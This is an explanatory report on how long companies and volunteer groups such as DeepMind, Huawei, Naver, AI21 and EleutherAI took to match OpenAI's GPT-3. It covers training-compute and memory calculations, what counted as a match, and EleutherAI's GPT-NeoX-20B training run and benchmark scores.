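# How long open groups took to replicate GPT-3-scale language models

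## GPT-3's release and what counts as matching it

GPT-3 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI described in a paper of 28 May 2020. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and produces text by repeating that prediction. What it learns is stored in its weights, or parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model without going through the developer. OpenAI did not publish the weights and offered access through its own servers, so an outside group that wanted its own model of this kind had to train one. The first weights of comparable size became available to outsiders in 2022, with OPT-175B from Meta, BLOOM from the BigScience research collaboration and GLM-130B from Tsinghua University. The volunteer collective EleutherAI also set out to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at 20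 billion parameters.

GPT-3 attracted interest because of what it could do without extra training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it "few-shot", with a handful of worked examples in the prompt, and "zero-shot", with none. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% few-shot, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier system. It correctly answered 71.2% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, slightly more than a specially tuned system that could look things up. But it trailed that system on Natural Questions, scoring 29.9% to its 44.5%.

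### What OpenAI published and what it kept

The paper gave a fairly full account of GPT-3's design. The model has 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide with 96 attention heads, and reads at most 2,048 tokens at once. (Attention is the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it.) It uses the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, except that layers with full attention alternate with layers whose attention is sparser and mostly local. Brown and colleagues also published the training settings: the optimiser and its constants, a peak learning rate of 0.00006 with its warm-up and decay, and a batch size that grew from 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens.

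"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists the share of the training mix that came from each source. Filtered pages from Common Crawl made up 60%, a collection called WebText2 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English-language Wikipedia 3%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) OpenAI drew more heavily, relative to their size, on the sources it thought were better, so the training run went through Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens more than three times and WebText2's 19 billion nearly three times, but used less than half of Common Crawl's 410 billion and less than half of the larger book collection's 55 billion.

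Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of it to 570 gigabytes with a classifier that favoured pages resembling its better sources, then removed near-duplicates. WebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. When describing the data in its paper, OpenAI said only that the two book collections were "internet-based". A reader could therefore assemble a dataset much like OpenAI's but could not reproduce it exactly.

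OpenAI did not release GPT-3's dataset, weights or training code. An archived copy of the companion GitHub repository, OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020), shows that the company did release samples of the model's output, small synthetic test sets for arithmetic and unscrambling words, language statistics for the training data, and counts of the overlap between that data and the benchmarks. OpenAI had made the repository read-only by 3 June 2020.

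On 11 June 2020, OpenAI launched an API that let customers' software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). Customers had to request access. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the opening phase as a free two-month private beta.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used the weights, whereas an API would serve small firms too. OpenAI could also withdraw API access from a customer who misused it, but could not recall a published model. This last reason marked a change from how the company had handled GPT-2. According to OpenAI's later comment to a US government agency, it had released successively larger versions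 of GPT-2, watched for misuse, and published the full weights when it saw little.

Microsoft was the one outside company that got more than API access. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's computing cluster, and on 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to the model. OpenAI (2020) announced the licence the same day without using the word "exclusive", and assured API customers that nothing would change for them. Neither company specified in its announcement what Microsoft had received. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Everyone else had only the paper and, if OpenAI approved them, the API.

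### How much computation the model took

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb that amounts to

C = 6ND

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (They wrote the last term as batch size times number of steps, which comes to the same thing.) The 6 has a simple origin. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, or 4. Researchers still use the formula well outside ordinary language modelling: *How Well Do Large-Scale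 Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to models of molecules.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so

C = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations because they start from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. That count can be derived from the network's published dimensions. By Kaplan and colleagues' approximation, the layers hold 12 × 96 × 12,288² parameters, or 173.9 billion. Nearly all of the rest are in the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers.

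The formula omits the computation for comparing tokens in the attention step. This omission would be serious for a small model with a long context, but for GPT-3 the error is under 2%. Kaplan and colleagues' correction term is about 4.8 billion operations per token in the forward pass, compared with 350 billion for the rest.

How long that much computation takes depends on the hardware. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated that training GPT-3 would take about 288 years on one V100, the Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) OpenAI used, and 34 days on 1,024 of the newer A100s. For the 34-day estimate, they assumed that each A100 would perform 140 trillion operations per second, which is 45% of its theoretical peak (a share known as utilisation). They also counted 8 operations per parameter per token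 instead of 6, because large runs commonly repeat the forward pass to avoid storing its intermediate results.

### Why the model has to be split up

More chips shorten the run, but only if the model fits on them, and a model needs far more memory in training than in use. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on saving memory, did the accounting for the usual method, in which the chips calculate with 16-bit numbers and the optimiser (Adam, which OpenAI also used) keeps its records in 32-bit ones. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. That is 16 bytes in all. For GPT-3,

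175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes,

which fills 35 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each before any of them has working memory for the calculation itself. GPUs with 80 gigabytes were still a recent arrival in 2021. On chips of 32 gigabytes, which Rajbhandari and colleagues treated as the current generation in 2019, the number is 88.

The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is a convention, and practice varies. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) counted 20 bytes for a model three times GPT-3's size because they also kept a 32-bit copy of the gradients. At that rate, GPT-3 would need 3.5 terabytes. OpenAI may have needed less than either figure suggests. The GPT-3 paper credits Prafulla Dhariwal with memory savings for "fully half-precision training". These figures exclude working memory, which Rajbhandari and colleagues put at around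 60 gigabytes for a 100-billion-parameter model with 32 text sequences in a batch, even after the usual memory-saving techniques.

Running GPT-3 takes much less hardware than training it. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 350 gigabytes, which five 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. OpenAI's point that few could have used the weights was fair for individuals and small firms in 2020, but less so for a university that owned a cluster.

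Sixteen-bit numbers take half the storage of 32-bit numbers, and arithmetic on them runs faster on GPUs with circuits built for it. They are also less precise, and very small updates to a weight can be lost to rounding, which is why the optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. Two 16-bit formats were in use. The older one, fp16, covers a narrow range of magnitudes, so large values can overflow. The other, bfloat16, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but records fewer digits.

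Engineers combine several kinds of parallelism to spread the work over many chips. The easiest to program is data parallelism, in which every worker holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch. The workers then combine their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. This saves no memory by itself, and Rajbhandari and colleagues found that a 32-gigabyte GPU ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. Their solution, ZeRO, splits the gradients, optimiser states and eventually the weights among the workers, so that each no longer has to store everything.

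Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, so that each GPU computes part of the same matrix multiplication. The GPUs must exchange results within every layer, which works well only over the very fast links inside one server, usually between eight GPUs. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

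Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs, and each GPU passes its results to the next. This requires much less data transfer, but the later GPUs sit idle at the start of each batch until the first results reach them, and again at the end while the earlier GPUs finish the backward pass. Splitting the batch into small pieces keeps more GPUs busy. With m pieces and p stages, the GPUs work for m / (m + p − 1) of the time, so twelve stages and 48 pieces give 81%.

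OpenAI used both ways of splitting a model for GPT-3 but described this only briefly in its paper. In April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, published their own method and code, which made it clearer how much engineering that brief description covered. They spread each copy of a GPT-3-sized model over 96 GPUs and ran 16 copies in parallel. At the speed they measured, training on 300 billion tokens would take 23 days on those 1,536 GPUs, compared with 74 days using ZeRO alone on the same number. Nvidia was testing its own system, and the paper acknowledges that ZeRO works better when combined with tensor parallelism. Even so, two groups with identical hardware and the same published recipe could finish weeks apart because of their training software.

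### Four tests of a match

A developer can claim to have matched GPT-3 in parameter count, training compute or benchmark scores, or by making an equivalent model available to others. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of nine models by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, is the fullest attempt to sort out such claims, and it uses two definitions. A "GPT-3-like" model is a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) trained to predict text with at least 10²³ FLOP. The stricter definition, "replication", requires a new model trained from scratch, with an architecture identical to the original's and performance within 2% of the original's on the same benchmarks.

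The dates below show how far apart the tests fall. The months run from the GPT-3 paper.

| Test | Event | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | DeepMind produces Gopher, which Cottier rates above GPT-3 | December 2020 | 7 months |
| Parameter count | Huawei and partners publish PanGu-α, with 200 billion parameters | April 2021 | 11 months |
| Training compute | Earliest date Cottier gives for a group of nine other GPT-3-like models | May 2021 | 12 months |
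| Weights, on application | Meta releases OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 months |
| Weights, for anyone | BigScience releases BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 months |

Gopher was larger than GPT-3 and passed the compute threshold, so the date in each of the first three rows would be December 2020 if models were dated by when they were produced. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until a year later. Cottier's date of May 2021 for the compute test makes sense only if it refers to models the public knew about.

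Parameter count is the easiest test to apply but the least informative, because a developer can train a very large network on too little text. PanGu-α, despite its size, stayed below Cottier's compute threshold. Conversely, GLM-130B has 45 billion fewer parameters than GPT-3, but Cottier thinks it is probably the better model.

Training compute reflects how long a model was trained. Cottier set his threshold at roughly a third of the compute GPT-3 used, so a 175-billion-parameter model crosses it after some 95 billion tokens, while a 20-billion-parameter model would need more than 800 billion. This lenient threshold is defensible because, by Cottier's estimate, developers who followed later findings on how to balance model size against data could have produced GPT-3's equivalent with about a third of the compute, or almost exactly 10²³ FLOP. But compute measures what went into training, and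 poor data or a badly run training job can waste much of it.

Benchmark scores come closest to what most people mean by "as good as GPT-3", but they depend heavily on how the model is prompted. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 itself scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot, when Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank. Another team could miss Cottier's 2% margin by several times that amount just by wording its prompts differently. GPT-3's scores are also an imperfect reference, because a bug in OpenAI's filtering left some benchmark text in the training data and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues compared results with and without the affected questions and found little difference on most tests, though not on all.

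Access is the most important test for anyone who wants to study or modify the model, and it varies between models. Meta gave the full OPT-175B weights to researchers whose applications it approved, while anyone could download BLOOM. A stricter standard would require a model that is both freely downloadable and indisputably better than GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident that no such model existed as of 15 November 2022, almost 30 months after the GPT-3 paper.

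This report measures lags from 28 May 2020, the date of the GPT-3 paper, as Cottier does. Outsiders learned that day that the model existed and roughly how to build it. Counting from the API launch would shorten every lag by two weeks. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published about four months sooner, so its lead over everyone else was longer than these lags, which cover only the time others needed to catch up.

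## Companies that matched GPT-3 first and kept their weights

By the time Meta gave outsiders the weights of OPT-175B in May 2022, developers in five countries had trained models of GPT-3's class. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had probably done so by December 2020. Companies in South Korea, Israel, China and the United States announced theirs between May 2021 and April 2022. All of them kept the weights private, though some let outsiders use a model through an interface, as OpenAI did. The table also lists PanGu-α, a Chinese model whose standing is less clear.

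| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Date | Lag from GPT-3 paper | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | Trained by December 2020, published December 2021 | 7 months to training, 18 to publication | None |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | 5 × 10²² or 5 × 10²³ | April 2021 | 11 months | None at publication |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | About 5 × 10²³, uncertain | May 2021 | 12 months | Naver's own interface, for smaller versions |
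| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | Over 10²³ | August 2021 | 14 months | API, open to anyone who signed up |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Over 10²³ | October 2021 | 16 months | Weights withheld |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ | October 2021 | 16 months | Weights withheld |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 billion | Over 10²³ | December 2021 | 18 months | Weights withheld |
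| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Over 10²³ | April 2022 | 22 months | Weights withheld |

"Over 10²³" marks models that Cottier lists as above his compute threshold. This is a minimum, and PaLM's true figure is far higher. By his account, no language model publicly known in November 2022 had cost more to train than PaLM.

### DeepMind's seven months

DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021, *Scaling Language Models*), as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, so the 6ND rule gives a training compute of 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.6 times GPT-3's.

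The December 2020 date comes from the paper's model card, a standard summary sheet, which labels it only "Model Date". Cottier takes it to mean the end of training. DeepMind gathered its web pages and code in November 2020, so if he is right, collecting them and training the model took two months at most. That is fast but plausible, because DeepMind spread the training run over more than one pod of 1,024 TPUs, the chips Google designs for machine learning.

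Gopher beat the best published result of any other language model, including GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG, on 100 of 124 tasks. It scored 60.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%. On a high-school reading test, Gopher scored 71.6% and GPT-3 46.8%. But Gopher did worse than GPT-3 on some of the tests OpenAI had featured. It answered 57.1% of TriviaQA's questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for GPT-3, and was about two points behind on zero-shot LAMBADA. It scored 23.7% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, slightly worse than random guessing.

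Cottier is 90% confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3, and these results support him on overall performance. Gopher would still fail his stricter test of replication, because DeepMind changed the architecture and many of the scores differ from GPT-3's by much more than 2%.

DeepMind managed this despite a flaw in the training. To save memory, it stored the weights in bfloat16 without the usual 32-bit copy. Rae and colleagues later found that rounding had left many parameters unchanged for long stretches. Tests on a much smaller model showed that keeping a 32-bit copy would have fixed the problem with little extra memory.

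The model card names DeepMind's own researchers as the intended users and rules out a public release.

### Why parameter counts mislead

PanGu-α, from Huawei and partners including Peking University and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory, has 207 billion parameters, 32 billion more than GPT-3, but Cottier is 90% confident that it is clearly the weaker model. From a chart of the training run, he estimates that the developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. That would put its training compute at 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's.

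Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) concede in *PanGu-α* that the model was "still under-trained" when they stopped. They give benchmark scores for the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. For the largest, with 207 billion, they instead give sample outputs and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text. Its perplexity was 15.6, compared with 17.7 for the 13-billion-parameter version, a 12% reduction for a sixteenfold increase in size.

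The estimate of 40 billion tokens conflicts with the paper's own training settings. Zeng and colleagues list 260,000 steps for the largest model, the first half with 2,048 text sequences per step and the second half with 1,024. Each sequence has 1,024 tokens, so the total is

130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 = 409 billion tokens,

or 5 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times Cottier's figure. One possible explanation is that the settings describe a planned schedule and the chart shows how far the run had got. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, a paper from Naver, still called the training of the 207-billion model "on-going work" that September. But Zeng and colleagues also say that they switched from 2,048 processors to 1,024 midway, and if that happened when the batch size changed, the run had already covered 273 billion tokens. If the higher figure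 is right, PanGu-α passed Cottier's compute threshold in April 2021, a month before the earliest date he gives for the other publicly known models. The parameter count is 207 billion in either case and cannot settle the matter.

Some earlier models had far more parameters but performed worse than GPT-3. According to *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post from August 2021, these were either mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or consisted only of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). Both kinds needed much less compute than a dense model of the same size.

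The South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a model with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021. Published estimates of its training compute differ about tenfold. Akronomicon, a database of large models, put it at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP without citing a source. Cottier prefers about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on the size of Naver's text collection and the speed of a smaller training run.

Akronomicon's low estimate is hard to believe because it would mean Naver used less compute to train its flagship than to train a model less than half the size. Kim and colleagues report that Naver trained this smaller, 82-billion-parameter version on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days with 1,024 A100 GPUs, which took 7.4 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. At the same speed, training the full model on 300 billion tokens would have taken about 67 days, and Naver had its supercomputer from October 2020. Naver also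 trained the smaller model on 300 billion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so even that model meets Cottier's definition of "GPT-3-like".

It is harder to judge whether HyperCLOVA performed as well as GPT-3. Naver tested its models in Korean and compared them with smaller specialised systems. The 82-billion-parameter version classified film reviews as positive or negative with 88.2% few-shot accuracy, slightly below the 89.7% of a model trained for the task. Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, so a direct comparison in either language would mostly have measured which language each model had learned. Cottier gives even odds that the 204-billion-parameter model is at least as capable as GPT-3.

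### From AI21 to Google

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had raised only about $35 million when it launched Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *Shashua's AI21 Labs launches breakthrough NLP model* reports the company's view that such models came almost exclusively from big technology companies' laboratories. AI21 wanted to compete with OpenAI in selling access to language models, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*. AI21's access terms were more open than OpenAI's had been at first. AI21 Labs' *Jurassic-1 Language Models and AI21 Studio* (2021) announced an open beta in which anyone could sign up and query the model immediately, but the company kept the weights.

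Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) compared Jurassic-1 with GPT-3 on text prediction and on zero-shot and few-shot tasks, and published their test suite. The text-prediction results cover the Pile, a public collection of text from many kinds of source, and DeepMind later compared them with results for its own, much larger model, Gopher. Jurassic-1 predicted the text better than GPT-3 in 14 of the 16 categories where both had figures. Against Gopher, it was ahead in seven, behind in eight and level in one. Most of the Jurassic-1 and GPT-3 figures are AI21's own measurements, and predicting text is a narrower skill than answering questions from a few examples. Still, AI21, a small company, had evidently built a model close to GPT-3 within about 14 months of the GPT-3 paper.

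Microsoft and Nvidia announced the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021. Microsoft had already built Turing-NLG, the largest language model before GPT-3, and Nvidia's researchers had led work on the Megatron-LM training software. Cottier judges the joint model better than GPT-3, but its extra size helped more on some tests than others. On the high-school reading test where Gopher scored 71.6%, Megatron-Turing NLG scored 47.9%, about one point more than GPT-3, which has a third as many parameters.

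Two Chinese companies followed with models that worked mainly in Chinese. The server maker Inspur reported using 4,095 petaflop/s-days of compute for Yuan 1.0, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan with computing support from Peng Cheng Laboratory and published it in December 2021. Cottier thinks both models are probably about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 is in English, but he infers this from their compute and did not compare them on tests. He considers PaLM, which Google published in April 2022, clearly much better than GPT-3.

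These developers had either large resources of their own or substantial outside funding. After surveying models up to September 2022, Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, volunteer group or government laboratory had replicated GPT-3 on its own. Such groups depended on what the developers of large models chose to release. HyperCLOVA was announced a year before Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers, and Gopher finished training about 17 months before. During that time, several companies besides OpenAI could have given outsiders a model of this class. Cottier expects developers of leading models to keep withholding them for competitive reasons, and AI21 had an obvious commercial reason to do so because it was selling access.

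### Why Google took longer than DeepMind

Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, and DeepMind trained Gopher on Google's chips. Yet Cottier estimates that Google needed 18 months to produce a model better than GPT-3, while DeepMind needed seven. He thinks this was mainly because DeepMind already understood how much there was to gain from making language models larger, while people at Google found the idea less interesting. He applies this explanation only to laboratories that could afford the compute. For developers in general, he considers access to compute the main obstacle.

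Cottier's direct evidence about the laboratories' priorities comes largely from two people. Geoffrey Irving, who is listed last on the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, partly for his AI safety research, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who had worked with language models, said that laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources even before OpenAI, but "it's unclear to me whether it would have been a priority".

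Irving's account is the stronger of the two because he describes a project he worked on. It also implies that Gopher took more than seven months to develop, since DeepMind had begun the work well before OpenAI published its paper. Cottier calls the speed unusual and warns against generalising from it. Turc's remark supports the view that Google had the means, but Cottier's explanation depends on Google's priorities, which she was uncertain about. Neither Irving nor Turc could compare how the two laboratories made their decisions.

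The gap also looks smaller on other measures. The Gopher and PaLM papers appeared four months apart. Google had already trained a 137-billion-parameter model, LaMDA-PT, by September 2021, and Cottier counts it as GPT-3-like in compute even though it probably performed worse. PaLM was a far larger undertaking than GPT-3 or Gopher, so some of the 18 months may reflect Google's ambition rather than a late start. PaLM shows that Google could pay for a very large run by 2022, but it is weaker evidence of what resources its researchers could have obtained in 2020.

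The laboratories may also have differed in more than attention. Cottier allows that OpenAI and DeepMind may have been about equally aware of what larger models could do, and that OpenAI may have been more willing to bet on them. The same could be true of Google. Two recollections are not enough to show whether a laboratory overlooked the opportunity or saw it and preferred to use its computing time on other projects. Showing that would require evidence of how each laboratory divided its chips among projects in 2020.

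## EleutherAI and GPT-NeoX-20B

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020, within weeks of the GPT-3 paper, to build a replica of GPT-3 and give it away. Its members were volunteers who met on the chat service Discord. Over the next 19 months they published a large training dataset and four language models, with 1.3, 2.7, 6 and 20 billion parameters. The last, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022, 20 months after the GPT-3 paper. It has about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and took about 18% as much training compute.

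### Free chips from Google

In a light-hearted retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that its members had not expected to get very far. Their one real asset was that Leahy still had free access to Google's TPU chips, which a Google research programme had given him for earlier work on GPT-2. An old EleutherAI "About" page calls the replication project GPT-Neo and gives its target as OpenAI's "massive 175B parameter language model".

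To use TPUs, the members had to write the training code in Google's TensorFlow software and split large models across chips with Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure add-on. They found both hard to work with and poorly documented. Even so, VentureBeat judged GPT-Neo "perhaps the furthest along" of several open-source efforts to recreate GPT-3.

### The Pile

OpenAI had kept its training text, so EleutherAI had to collect its own. The members looked at typical pages from Common Crawl, GPT-3's main source, and decided to look for something better. After months of work they published the Pile on 1 January 2021. It contains 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, which Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, sort into five groups:

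- academic and professional writing, including medical papers, arXiv preprints, court opinions and patents
- web pages, including Common Crawl, English Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange
- three collections of books
- dialogue, such as film subtitles, chat logs and proceedings of the European Parliament
- a miscellaneous group of computer code from GitHub, mathematics problems and the emails of the energy company Enron

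The Pile contains far more science, law and code than GPT-3's training data, which came only from web pages, books and Wikipedia. Black and colleagues call the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" when comparing their model with GPT-3. AI21 Labs also trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile.

Like OpenAI, EleutherAI repeated its better sources more often than the rest. It did not remove duplicate text. Several groups later reported that removing duplicates improved their models, but EleutherAI lacked the resources to test this at scale and had seen no noticeable effect in small experiments.

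### CoreWeave's offer and the wait for GPUs

The day after the Pile appeared, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would provide the GPUs for a model of GPT-3's scale. Neither side paid the other. In return for the GPUs, EleutherAI promised to thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the weights, and distil the model, which means training a smaller, cheaper-to-run model to imitate it. Stella Biderman, who announced the deal, told members that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and about breaking Microsoft's monopoly. CoreWeave also had a commercial use for the model. It and a partner, Anlatan, offered GPT-NeoX-20B through their own online service a week before anyone could download the weights.

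EleutherAI now needed training software for GPUs, so it began a new codebase, GPT-NeoX. The code built on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, a library that includes ZeRO. By July 2021, the members reported that it could handle a model of 175 billion parameters or more. But they did not have the GPUs to train one, because a worldwide shortage had delayed CoreWeave's cluster.

Meanwhile, EleutherAI's members used the TPUs for smaller models. They had trained two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, mostly as practice, and left the weights on their hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. The demand surprised them, and people downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face.

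Ben Wang and others then wrote simpler TPU software and trained GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. The profile *EleutherAI*, on the website LifeArchitect, dates the model's release to 8 June 2021, 12 months after the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI reported that it performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of the smaller models that OpenAI had trained alongside the main one. That version had a twenty-sixth of the full model's parameters.

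### The training run

CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021. It had twelve servers, each with eight 40-gigabyte A100 GPUs, for a total of 96. The servers exchanged data over InfiniBand, a fast network that the members had not used before. EleutherAI recalled in a second retrospective that its first tests went badly and that it took two weeks of trial and error to get the system working properly. The public log of the run, Weights & Biases' *GPT-NeoX 20B Pretraining*, dates from 4 November.

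At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model needs 320 gigabytes during training, which would fill the memory of one of these servers and leave no room for the calculation itself. EleutherAI put a full copy of the model on each of the twelve servers and used the simplest form of ZeRO, which divides the optimiser state among the copies. This reduced the requirement to about 5 bytes per parameter, or 100 gigabytes per server. Within each server, EleutherAI split the layers into four pipeline stages and divided each stage between two GPUs, so only the exchange of gradients between copies had to cross the slower links between servers.

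The group did not have the resources to test different training settings on a model this large, so it took most of them from the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had listed learning rates of 0.0001 for its 13-billion-parameter model and 0.00006 for its 175-billion-parameter model, and EleutherAI chose a value between the two. Black and colleagues' paper gives this value as 0.0000097, but their configuration file has 0.000097. Only the second is between OpenAI's rates, so the first must be a misprint. The batch size, about 3.15 million tokens, was the same as for the largest GPT-3 model.

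EleutherAI changed GPT-3's architecture in several ways. It used full attention in every layer, which was simpler to program than OpenAI's alternating pattern. It encoded token positions with rotary embeddings, a newer method that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. It also ran the two main parts of each layer, attention and the feed-forward network, in parallel instead of one after the other. This last change had raised training speed by 15% in earlier EleutherAI software.

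The side-by-side design led to a mistake. Each layer rescales its input with a step called layer normalisation (LN), and the members meant both parts to share one such step:

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₁(x))

Their code instead gave each part its own:

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x))

EleutherAI noticed the error only when it was too far into training to start again. Small experiments afterwards showed no difference in performance, so the error probably did little harm.

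EleutherAI's members wanted to keep every checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) for later research, but had not set aside enough storage. They had to move old checkpoints elsewhere by hand, and the run crashed more than once because they forgot.

EleutherAI had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens, and release the model at the end of 2021. The model was still improving after that pass, so the members began a second. They ended training on 25 January 2022, announced the model at the start of February and released the weights on 9 February under a permissive licence. Black and colleagues believed it was then the largest dense model of its type with publicly available weights.

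### How much compute it took

The run lasted 150,000 steps, which at 3.15 million tokens a step comes to 472 billion tokens. EleutherAI's retrospective gives 400 billion, apparently as a round number. With the larger count, the 6ND rule gives

C = 6 × 20 billion × 472 billion = 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.

Cottier's figure is much higher, 9.3 × 10²². Most of the difference probably comes from what each figure counts. Black and colleagues report that each GPU sustained 117 trillion operations per second (117 TFLOP/s) and that training took 1,830 hours, or 76 days. Multiplying these gives

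96 × 117 × 10¹² × 1,830 × 3,600 = 7.4 × 10²² FLOP.

EleutherAI repeated the forward pass to save memory, so the chips did 8ND operations instead of 6ND. The total is 7.6 × 10²² operations, within 3% of the hardware figure, so the reported speed seems to include the repeated work.

The length of the run may explain the rest of the gap. At the reported speed, the cluster would have needed about 96 days to reach Cottier's total, 20 more than Black and colleagues recorded. Estimating compute from chip time and speed, a method described by the research institute Epoch AI, requires accurate dates for the run. The 6ND figure is the right one to compare with GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ because it leaves out repeated work. By either estimate, GPT-NeoX-20B falls below Cottier's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a "GPT-3-like" model.

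The cluster's speed also shows how long GPT-3 itself would have taken on it. At 117 TFLOP/s per GPU,

3.15 × 10²³ / (96 × 117 × 10¹²) = 28 million seconds,

or 325 days. Even this is optimistic if the 117 includes repeated work. EleutherAI's useful speed was then nearer 90 TFLOP/s, and GPT-3 would have taken about 424 days. That speed is 29% of an A100's peak, just below the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, so better software could have shortened the wait but not to a few months.

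Black told Cottier that the group spent essentially no money of its own on the project. At the Google Cloud price Cottier uses for A100s, about $2.90 per GPU-hour, the final run would have cost around half a million dollars. Testing and evaluation took another 920 hours on the same cluster.

### How it compared with GPT-3

Black and colleagues compared their model with the four GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API. OpenAI had not confirmed their sizes, but the group took Curie to have 6.7 billion parameters and DaVinci to be the full model with 175 billion. These are zero-shot scores, in per cent:

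| Test | Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | DaVinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 64.9 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |
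| Two-digit subtraction | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

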